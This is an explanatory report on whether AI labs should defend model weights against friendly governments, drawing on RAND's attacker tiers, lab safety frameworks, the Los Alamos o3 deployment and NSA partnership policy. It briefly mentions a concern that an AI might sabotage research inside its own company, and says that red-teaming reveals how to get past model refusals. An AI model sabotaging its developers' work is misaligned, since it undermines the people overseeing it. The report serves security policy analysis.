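# Should AI labs defend against friendly governments? Home and allied states in security planning

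## What would a friendly government want from an AI lab, and how could it get it?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They keep their strongest models on guarded servers and sell access to them over the internet. Their security teams prepare mainly for theft by hostile states and criminals, and their published plans contain little about friendly governments. These governments also want things from the labs, and some can use contracts, courts and intelligence agencies to get them.

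A friendly government can get access lawfully, for example by buying a service or serving a valid order on the lab. Access is contested when the lab disputes the demand or the authority behind it, and covert when the lab doesn't know about it. The lab's options depend heavily on which kind of access it faces.

### Model weights and the value of a copy

A trained model consists mostly of a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. In a study of how labs could protect their weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) explained that a thief gets the benefit of everything that went into training without paying for it. Outside estimates put the computing bill alone at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the model's architecture (its basic structure) and the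 computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

When a lab hosts its own model, every request passes through machines that the lab controls. It can log the request, filter the answer or close the account. The lab loses these controls when someone else runs a copy. The copy may still refuse some requests because the lab trained it to, but the holder can retrain it until it stops refusing. RAND judged that for anyone with the weights, misuse "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". A lab also cannot recall a copy that has leaked. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly.

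Governments may also want a lab's know-how, including the techniques that make training cheaper and models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, examines these techniques. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. They can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They are worth most to a state with the chips, data and engineers to use them, whereas stolen weights are useful almost at once.

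### Threat models and RAND's scales

A threat model specifies which attackers a defender intends to stop and what means they have. Without one, "secure" means very little, since a lock that stops a burglar may not stop an intelligence service. Much of this debate now uses the five operational capacity categories for attackers (OC1 to OC5) from RAND's report. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

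| Category | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
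| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

Five security levels (SL1 to SL5) match the five categories, so a system at SL3 should probably stop an OC3 attacker. RAND was more cautious about SL5, writing only that one could plausibly claim it would stop most OC5 operations. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach and expected that labs would need help from the national security community to achieve it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 sites that run trained models, though with limited connectivity and fixed software. The experts whom RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed sharply about defending against the strongest attackers. Some thought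 the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

When RAND analyzes state attackers, it mostly assumes that a foreign nation is trying to copy the weights in secret. It adds that labs would have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. This is because the capabilities that define OC4 and OC5 include legal cover and the interception of communications infrastructure, which a foreign service has to build from a distance. A home government may already have them, along with police and courts, although its own law restrains it more at home than abroad.

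### Home, allied and host states

The home state is the country where the lab has its headquarters, which is the United States for OpenAI and Anthropic. An allied state cooperates with the home state on security and intelligence. The United Kingdom, for example, shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, which also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A host state has the lab's staff, offices or data centres on its territory. One example is the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025 that they would build a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

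One government can hold two of these positions, as Britain does when an American lab opens a London office. "Friendly" covers all three, as long as the lab does not treat the government as an adversary. The word describes the lab's attitude and does not guarantee how the government will behave.

### What governments ask for

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American military networks. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name the companies in talks with the agency. The article also cites a New York Times report that the NSA was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses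 in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

Kosiba's wish is also policy under NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in the national security agencies. It directs the agencies to form close partnerships with industry and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. A separate order invites developers to let the government test certain models for up to 30 days before wider release, which need not involve handing over weights. Governments may also want a model on different terms from everyone else. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, began over the company's limits on some military uses.

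One form of access is a hosted model, where the agency sends requests to a system that the company controls. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers this way in August 2026, through a service with federal security authorisation. The company can still update the model or cut off access, and the contract determines how much of the agency's requests the company may see.

An agency can instead run a copy inside its own network. RAND lists this as on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently. If the agency controls the machines, it already has custody of the weights. The developer may keep some control over that copy through a licence, its own technicians, or confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights even while the model runs. In 2024, RAND considered this technology promising but not yet ready for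 production use.

Full custody removes those limits. The agency may duplicate the weights, retrain the model, move it to another site or share it. A restricted copy comes with rules against this, but in practice the only safeguard may be a contract clause covering a network that the developer cannot inspect.

Agencies have a reason to want the stronger forms. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. An agency that relies on a company's service can be cut off by anything that interrupts the company, including other parts of the same government. A local copy that couldn't be shut off from outside would have kept working.

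### Four ways in

A government usually gets access with the lab's consent, under a contract that sets the level of access. This is the simplest form of lawful access, though the lab may sign under pressure if the government is a large customer or a regulator.

Through legal compulsion, a government can order a lab to do something and penalize it for refusing. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) recounts an export-control dispute in June 2026, when the US government limited foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models and the company temporarily disabled a model as a result. That directive only restricted use of the models. An order to hand over a copy of the weights would need different legal authority, and the lab could challenge it in court.

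A government could also steal a model's weights through covert intrusion, which needs no signed order or contract. RAND found 38 ways of getting at weights, including unknown software flaws, wiretaps and tampering with suppliers' equipment. The largest intelligence services plainly have the means to do this. RAND cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, though this doesn't show that an American agency would break into an American lab.

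The remaining route is to use an insider. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the target company. Insiders already have a badge and a password, so many outer defences don't stop them. An employee could also pass material to the home state out of sincere patriotism, which is harder to screen for than greed.

A criminal case in California shows why a lab might worry about a partner government recruiting its employees. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced on 13 October that an OpenAI employee had been charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, gives the details. Prosecutors accuse the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of hiding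 a recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI venture.

Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought tickets home for the engineer's wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Agents arrested the engineer days before his own one-way flight, ABC News reported in *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

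Saudi Arabia is a long-standing security partner of the United States, so it fits the definition of an allied state. These remain allegations, though, and the announced charge of interception does not prove that the Saudi state directed him. If the account is right, the target was OpenAI's plans and people. The case does not involve model weights, which OpenAI says it stores apart from its main code repository.

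### The friendly state as thief, and as the place thieves go

Debates about government access often confuse two dangers that call for different defences. The friendly state may itself be the attacker, taking a model that the lab did not offer or using one in ways that the lab did not allow. It may also be a leak channel, if it behaves exactly as agreed but a hostile intelligence service steals the model from it.

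The leak channel relies on a method in RAND's list of attacks, the theft of sensitive data from additional, less secure copies. A lab can guard its own servers well and still lose the weights from a second site. Some evidence suggests that government sites are less secure than their classification implies. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to the head of the NSA. Blaze News, which reported the remark, also cites an Associated Press account of the model finding weaknesses in secure government systems during a test. Warner was speaking second-hand, the AP relied on an anonymous official, and a weakness found in a test may never have let a spy in. Still, both accounts are relevant to how safe a copy of the weights would be on such a network.

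The lab's own site may be no better. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some OpenAI workers had warned internally that weak controls would let outsiders, including foreign governments, fairly easily obtain sensitive details of its technology. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work and invests heavily in security. If those workers were right, moving weights to a hardened government facility could reduce the chance of theft by a hostile state, but it would also give the friendly state everything it needed to misuse the model. If the government instead uses the model through a hosted service, officials can do less with it and there is one fewer copy to guard, but the lab alone has to stop an OC5 attacker.

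### A model on a classified network

OpenAI's work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories is an example of all of this. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes an agreement under which the company would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico, for researchers there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. According to a passage from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* on LessWrong, an OpenAI representative delivered the weights of the model o3 in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security.

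Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by late August OpenAI's o3 model was running on the Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. The planned work included research on how plutonium ages.

OpenAI consented, and the access was lawful. The government got a copy of the model inside its own network, which gives it much more access than hosted use would. Los Alamos's announcement does not mention who can read the weight files, whether the operators may retrain the model, or what OpenAI can see of its use, so an outsider cannot tell how far the arrangement falls short of full custody.

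Once the copy is on site, the government has no need to break into OpenAI for o3. It would need to compel OpenAI only if the company wanted the model back and officials wanted to keep it. That is hypothetical, but a Los Alamos official told Vox that he was surprised how fast people had come to depend on the tool, and agencies are reluctant to give up tools they depend on. The on-site copy also means that insiders now include people whom OpenAI did not hire and cannot dismiss.

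The attacker worry depends on whether anyone in government could use or change o3 outside the agreement without OpenAI finding out. A classified network makes that easier to hide from the company, though no public evidence suggests that it has happened. The leak-channel worry depends on how well Los Alamos guards its machines against foreign services, which have obvious reasons to target a nuclear weapons laboratory whether or not it holds an AI model.

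The stakes with o3 were modest. OpenAI had publicly released it in April 2025, so a thief would have gained private, unmonitored use of a model that anyone could already query for a fee. If the same briefcases carried a model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release, stealing them could give a hostile state a capability it could not buy.

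## Do published security plans count friendly governments as attackers?

The most detailed published security plans do not name friendly governments as attackers. They seldom name hostile governments either, because they sort attackers by skill and money, not nationality. An allied intelligence service that tried to steal a model would therefore fall into the same tier as an equally capable hostile one. But the study that supplied much of the field's vocabulary sets aside the lab's own government in a caveat, and that government has ways of getting a model that the tiers do not measure.

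### How RAND built its attacker tiers

That vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses RAND's SL4 as its benchmark for strong security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused all five attacker tiers in their study of algorithmic know-how.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people (31 according to their conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security. Six worked on information security for government national security bodies, and six were prominent security experts in industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two were specialists in insider threats. None of these groups seems likely to include a lawyer who has fought a government demand for data.

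The researchers listed an attack method if they found evidence that someone had used it. They also included methods that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public proof. They sorted the 38 methods into nine categories. Experts then helped score each method from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation in each tier, from OC1 to OC5, was to succeed with it against an average technology company with basic security. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so they matter mainly to a lab that expects a state to attack it. RAND used the scores to decide which protective measures belonged at each security level.

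RAND's tiers don't depend on the attacker's nationality. Each tier has a title that suggests typical attackers, but RAND says the definition overrides the title. By those definitions, the NSA belongs at or near the top, whoever its target is. RAND's appendix uses American operations as examples of what a strong attacker can do. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened the devices' encryption. The appendix also cites reports that the NSA planted a backdoor (a deliberate hidden flaw) in a random number generator used for encryption.

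RAND lists a military takeover among its 38 methods, next to an armed break-in. A foreign army would have to invade to seize a data centre in Virginia, but the American government already has troops there. Any host state likewise has forces close to the data centres on its territory.

RAND's caveat about home governments comes at the end of its chapter on attacks, as the last of several reasons its estimates may be too low. RAND usually assumes a foreign thief working in secret. That assumption leaves out the home state, governments that openly serve an order, and governments that misuse or alter a model on the lab's servers without copying it. When RAND warned about intelligence services that operate at home, it did not name the countries or rescore the attacks for them, so an American lab has to decide for itself whether the warning applies to the United States.

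The existing scores would be a poor guide for such a lab. RAND asked its experts to consider whether an attacker could use a method and whether it would be willing to, given the costs and risks. A foreign service risks having its agents arrested and its government sanctioned. A home service has less to fear from the police, but it could face a court case, an angry legislature and the loss of a useful supplier. These differences could make a covert operation by a home service more or less likely than RAND's scores imply.

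### What the companies have written

Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will manage the most severe risks from their models. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of a threat actor linked to hacking or to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from the frameworks as they stood on 21 April 2026. His survey mostly covers people who might misuse a model, so it may omit attackers mentioned in a company's plans for guarding its weights.

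Anthropic has been more explicit about thieves. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, that the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. The table compares this document with the company's current policy, the two RAND studies and the passages Zhang quotes from four other companies.

| Document | Wording on states | Treatment of friendly states | Source |
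|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's study of model weights, 2024 | Most state analysis assumes "a foreign nation" | Home state set aside with a warning; allies not distinguished from other foreign states | RAND |
| RAND's study of algorithmic insights, 2026 | The summary ranks adversaries by operational capacity | Not mentioned in the summary | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 report, May 2025 | "Nation-state attackers" and state-compromised insiders are out of scope | Not distinguished from hostile states | Anthropic |
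| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Covers users "backed by top-tier states" | Not mentioned; exempts actors under a credible safety regime | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2.0, April 2025 | "Non-state actors", "terrorists", "professional hackers" | None in the quoted passages | Zhang |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | "Well-resourced state actors", in connection with hacking | None singled out in the quoted passages | Zhang |
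| Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2.0, April 2026 | "A well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | None in the quoted passages | Zhang |
| xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, December 2025 | No state actor in the quoted passages | None in the quoted passages | Zhang |

Of the passages Zhang quotes from the twelve companies, only Google DeepMind's explicitly mention state attackers, and they do not name the states.

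Google DeepMind also argues that theft is less of a concern for weapons of mass destruction, because the people who would gain most from a model's help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be as capable of stealing weights as an OC3 group. This reasoning ranks threats by how much each attacker would gain from the model. A state that already employs weapons scientists would gain less, so it ranks lower, whether it is friendly or hostile.

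Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2025. Its ASL-3 standard aimed to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state-sponsored groups that attack many targets at once. It excluded state programmes that targeted Anthropic specifically, whether through new hacking techniques or a compromised employee. The company said it excluded them because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

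Anthropic widened its exclusion of employees on 14 May 2025. According to the change log in its policy, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every insider working for a state and every sophisticated insider. Anthropic counted insiders as sophisticated if they had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The people best placed to copy the weights were therefore outside the standard, although Anthropic still required a second person to approve access.

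Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It thought that a weapons disaster would require many people to get an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees. For AI research, it worried mainly that the AI itself would sabotage work inside the company. Neither reason depends on which government the employee is helping, so the standard excluded an engineer who copied weights for either the NSA or Chinese intelligence.

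Anthropic's current policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, again covers attacks by states. The strictest part applies when a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or when AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic says that a developer at that point should make a strong argument that theft of its weights won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if a leading state backs the thieves. The developer should also restrict its own insiders, including the chief executive.

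These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. In its narrower plan for itself, it promises ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers. It also promises to keep central logs of all critical AI development work, so it can search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders.

The recommendations also exempt some potential attackers. Developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not under "a credible industry-wide safety regime", and actors inside such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. The wording best fits rival AI companies, since they have weights to protect from each other, but it could also cover a government that has its own frontier models and is bound by the same rules.

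It is unclear whether the exemption would cover the home state. Anthropic expects that the regime could be national regulation, which the home government would enforce but might not be subject to. In that case, the policy read literally would still count that government as a possible attacker if someone judged it strong and plausible enough. Anthropic does not explain how to make that judgement for a friendly state. An allied government outside the regime would not be exempt just for being an ally.

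### Why protection against OC5 may not stop the home state

If a lab did reach SL5, it would have roughly the right defence against an allied intelligence service working from abroad. The service has no authority over the lab's headquarters, so it must hack, recruit or eavesdrop as any other foreign service would. An allied state that hosts one of the lab's data centres can do more, since it can send police there, but its powers are weaker where the headquarters and most of the staff are elsewhere.

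The home state can give orders to the whole company. RAND's SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in one still faces seven others. The layers are independent only in a technical sense, because the same company controls all of them. If a government lawfully orders the company to hand over its weights and the company complies, its staff will open every layer themselves, even if each one works as designed.

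Some SL5 measures might still hinder a government order. RAND recommends encryption keys that nobody can recover by another route, so a lab could not decrypt a backup copy after destroying the key. But the lab needs at least one working copy to serve its customers, and an order could cover that copy.

Strong security probably matters more when the lab contests a demand. Government agents who seized servers holding encrypted weights would gain little without the keys, and the delay might give the lab time to reach a court. How much time depends on the law and on how staff respond to officials' threats of penalties. RAND's levels do not measure either factor.

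SL5 helps most against covert access. A home agency that wanted to copy weights secretly would still have to get past isolated networks, constant supervision and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. But the agency would start with advantages, some of which come from the security programme itself.

One of these advantages is the lab's staff. At SL4, RAND wants the security testers to have experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. At SL5, it wants protection equivalent to what the United States requires for its most sensitive secrets. For the top levels of protection for know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add vetting of personnel to government standards. Such vetting helps to find people with ties to a foreign power. Someone who served loyally in an American agency would probably pass easily, but is also the kind of person that agency could most easily ask for a favour.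 No public evidence shows that an agency has done this at an AI lab, but better vetting would do little to prevent it.

Suppliers raise a similar problem. SL5 requires a lab to build its own hardware and software or buy from an "extremely reliable source". To an American lab worried about China, an American supplier with government approval looks reliable, but it looks less so if the lab is worried about an American agency. Crypto AG's customers presumably considered the company reliable, but the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it.

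The home state would also be harder to deal with after a lab found an intruder. A company that discovers a foreign theft can call the police or the FBI. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for preventing misuse lists the ability to alert law enforcement as an example of a quick response. If the intruder works for the lab's own government, the lab can go to a court, a legislator or a journalist. It might win a court order to delete the copy, but it would struggle to check that every copy was gone.

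None of this makes a secret operation by the home state likely. An agency that can buy a service or negotiate for its own copy of the model has little reason to risk a scandal by stealing one. The risk grows when the company refuses, because the agency still wants the model but can no longer get it by agreement.

### Why the plans might leave friendly governments out

Neither RAND nor Anthropic says why it left out friendly governments. Anthropic explained why its 2025 standard excluded state attackers in general, and RAND acknowledged assuming that the state attacker was foreign. Any further explanation has to be inferred from the documents and the companies' position.

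The simplest explanation for leaving out friendly governments is that security plans tend to sort attackers by capability. Anthropic's current policy does not name China, Russia or any other country as a threat, so its omission of the United States and Britain is weak evidence that Anthropic trusts them. This explanation does not apply to RAND's main state analysis, which assumes the attacker is foreign.

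The kinds of harm that the frameworks cover may also matter. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, which it describes as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Separate documents, including its usage policy, cover other concerns. A government that used a model to monitor its political opponents would do serious damage, but Anthropic might not class that damage as catastrophic. Because the threat model is based on the harms the policy covers, it would then leave out a government that is dangerous mainly in this way.

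Some plans may also leave out friendly governments simply because the plans are vague or incomplete. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, and concentrated on familiar categories such as weapons and hacking. However, the scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more than it has promised.

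Companies have legal reasons to word their frameworks carefully. Stelling and colleagues point out that California requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. In the European Union, companies that sign the AI Act's Code of Practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Officials would therefore read any passage that named a friendly government as an attacker, and the passage could oblige the company to defend against that government. It might also offend a large customer, or an agency whose help the company needs against foreign spies. These motives are plausible, but nothing in the frameworks shows that they influenced the wording.

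The companies may also have unpublished plans. RAND accepted that AI organisations cannot responsibly share everything they know about their threats and defences. Anthropic allows itself to remove material from its published risk reports to comply with national security restrictions. It promises to disclose when it has done so, but that promise does not cover its internal security plans. A lab could have rules for an unexpected visit from federal agents, or a list of staff who must approve any government request, without mentioning either in public. The labs have made few public commitments about friendly governments, but outsiders cannot tell from this how well the labs have prepared for them.

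## How much do AI labs depend on their own government's agencies for protection?

AI labs do most of their day-to-day security themselves. They depend on their government mainly for things that only a state can do, such as intercepting a foreign intelligence service's messages or searching a suspect's home. In the United States, much of this help would come from the NSA, which also wants to use the labs' models. A lab that accepts the help gives the agency lawful access to information about its staff and networks. The government could later use that information in a contested or covert attempt to get the model.

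### What a company cannot supply for itself

A company can watch its own machines, but the first signs of a foreign operation may be in messages that only an intelligence agency can intercept. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security made foreign operations against the AI sector a top intelligence priority and directed agencies to give developers timely warnings, MeriTalk reported. In June 2026, the White House replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which has looser wording. It requires agencies to form security partnerships with "willing" companies, and these partnerships "may include" threat intelligence.

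Labs also need help with attribution (working out who is behind an attack), though they can do some of it themselves. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that OpenAI suggested the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation, training one model to imitate another's answers, to build its R1 model. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models. The agencies also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). A lab may be able to link a group of accounts to a company, but it would struggle to find out what Chinese officials knew.

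Employers can check references and public records, but government investigators also look at an applicant's finances, may interview friends and relatives, and give some applicants a polygraph test. AI Frontiers reports that this can take months or years. By some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, so investigators might not be able to complete checks on many of the people a lab wants to hire. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study of model weights, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on frontier models.

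Labs may also not know who is trying to recruit their staff. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, secretly received $14,800 a month from a Chinese firm, according to a New York Times report cited in SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024). A jury later convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In the OpenAI bugging case, the engineer and the Saudi royal communicated on WhatsApp, and prosecutors don't say in their filing whether the royal told him to plant the device, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026). Employers generally have no right to read private messages like these, but the FBI can seek a warrant. A counterintelligence agency may also recognise a recruiter from cases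 at other companies.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) concluded that leaving companies to defend themselves against a determined state is "a recipe for failure". He wanted government audits of their data centres and federal vetting of staff who work on high-risk models. He was writing about Chinese and Russian espionage, and did not consider what the American government might do with the access his plan would give it.

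### The agencies and their other jobs

| Agency | Help for labs | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| NSA (US) | Threat intelligence and technical advice | Intercepts foreign communications, hacks foreign networks and uses AI models |
| FBI (US) | Investigates spies and thieves on American soil | Can also investigate a lab or its staff |
| CISA (US) | Publishes warnings and coordinates repairs to software flaws | Sets security rules for civilian federal agencies |
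| NCSC (UK) | Advises on cybersecurity and helps with serious attacks | Belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency |
| NPSA (UK) | Advises on physical security, insiders and foreign recruiters | Belongs to MI5, Britain's domestic security service |

The FBI has the clearest role in stopping spies inside American labs. Its director called protecting this technology "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities" after the OpenAI arrest, according to the Department of Justice. Arnold complained that federal agents mostly catch spies after they have got in. He supported a bill that would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a security guide for advanced AI, but thought it would work only if the FBI's counterintelligence division cooperated.

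Of the agencies in the table, CISA has the least obvious conflict of interest, because it has no spying role. The British agencies matter to Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American parent company, and to American labs with offices in Britain. The NCSC and NPSA publish much of their general advice, so a lab can follow it without telling either agency anything.

### What each service would reveal

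Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop the partnerships. The work runs through the AI Security Center, which the NSA set up in 2023 to help protect AI systems. The section lists six possible services but does not specify what a company would have to disclose to get them. The likely disclosures depend on how each service works.

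An agency that only sends a lab a list of hostile internet addresses could learn almost nothing about the lab. To point out the flaws that matter to a particular lab, though, the agency needs to know which software, suppliers and sites it uses. If the lab finds a match on its network and reports back, the agency also learns where the lab's defences failed. Only people with a security clearance may read classified warnings, so the government would have a say in who at the lab could know about a threat.

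The memo mentions distillation attacks. To trace one, investigators have to examine which accounts sent which requests, so a joint investigation could expose the records of ordinary customers as well as suspects.

Joint red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, could target a lab's network or a model's safeguards. Attacking the network gives the testers a list of tested ways in and shows them how quickly the security team notices an intrusion. Attacking the safeguards teaches them how to get past the model's refusals. A lab could limit what the agency learns by having its own staff run the tests on the agency's advice.

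Vetting would give the government personal information about a lab's staff. American security clearance forms ask about relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and the government keeps the answers. The names a lab submitted for the strictest checks would also show who could access its weights. An agency that wanted a covert source could use these files to decide whom to approach. Employees on visas might be especially vulnerable to pressure, because the government holding their file also decides whether they can stay in the country.

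A lab doing joint research would have to explain which attacks it can't yet stop. The memo reserves joint research for work that the private sector cannot do alone, so it would probably concern the lab's most serious weaknesses. An agency that helped design a safeguard would also know how it worked and might be able to weaken it, as the NSA reportedly did with a random number generator used for encryption. Letting independent experts inspect the design would reduce this risk.

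A government agency that reviewed a data centre's security would see its floor plans, guard rotas and network connections, and would probably learn which machines hold the model weights. The same information would help officials seize the machines under an order the lab disputed.

The last service is technical support like that given to defence contractors. The NSA's services for contractors include a filter that checks the addresses a company's computers look up and blocks connections to known malicious websites. They also include scans of the company's internet-facing machines to find those that need repairs. A lab would reveal less if an outside firm ran the filter and reported only the malicious connections to the agency.

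None of these services requires the lab to hand over its weights, but an agency that provided all six would know a lot about how to steal them.

### The protector also wants the models

The memo NSPM-11 had already given the NSA a part in protecting AI models when Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said in August 2026 that it wanted "access to all the models". The memo also makes the NSA's director one of the officials who must set up exchanges of data and models between national security agencies. Defense One reported that a separate June order on testing before release lets the director decide which models are advanced enough to qualify, after consulting other offices.

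The director also commands the NSA's hackers. The agency recently revived its elite hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, and a former official said the unit would get a significantly larger budget from October, according to a Washington Post report carried in Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026). The NSA has the skills to break into a lab, and it could learn the lab's weak points by protecting it while also wanting to use its models.

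Defense One pointed out that Kosiba could have meant hosted use, a local copy or access for testing the security of classified networks. Any of these could be lawful and have the lab's agreement. Kosiba said that humans would check that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law. Nothing in his remarks suggests that the agency would withhold protection from a lab that refused it access.

NSPM-11 nevertheless links the two relationships. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system their missions depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. A lab that offers only a hosted model may not meet this condition. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies. They can make exceptions for up to a year for certain reasons, including threat intelligence sharing.

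A dispute over how the government uses a lab's model could therefore stop the lab from receiving warnings, at least if the warnings come under a contract. The section 4(c) partnerships may not require a contract. Agencies may also disagree with each other. The NSA used Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with the company, which shows that the NSA still wanted the model but not that it was still protecting Anthropic.

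### Can the government keep protection and spying apart?

A lab can take some help without giving anything back. The September advisory on distillation describes warning signs and countermeasures, such as subtly changing the answers sent to suspicious accounts, that any lab can use without contacting the NSA. But ExecutiveGov's summary dates the Chinese campaigns to late 2024 or earlier, so the public advisory came nearly two years after they began. Agencies may have warned labs privately much sooner. Attackers can also learn from public warnings what defenders know, so agencies have a reason to keep their best information for private channels.

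A lab that preferred a civilian agency could go to CISA, but the information might not stay there. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where AI developers can report software flaws their models find. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury and the Department of War, which contains the NSA, also help run it. Participation is voluntary, and Mondaq advises companies to consider how Gold Eagle handles confidentiality. The article does not say whether the NSA's hackers can see the reports.

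The NSA has changed how it separates defence from attack several times. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the defensive branch out of the agency, but the government did not do so. About three years later, the NSA tried to merge its offensive and defensive organisations in a reorganisation called NSA21. Current and former officials now consider NSA21 a failure that created bureaucratic confusion, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026).

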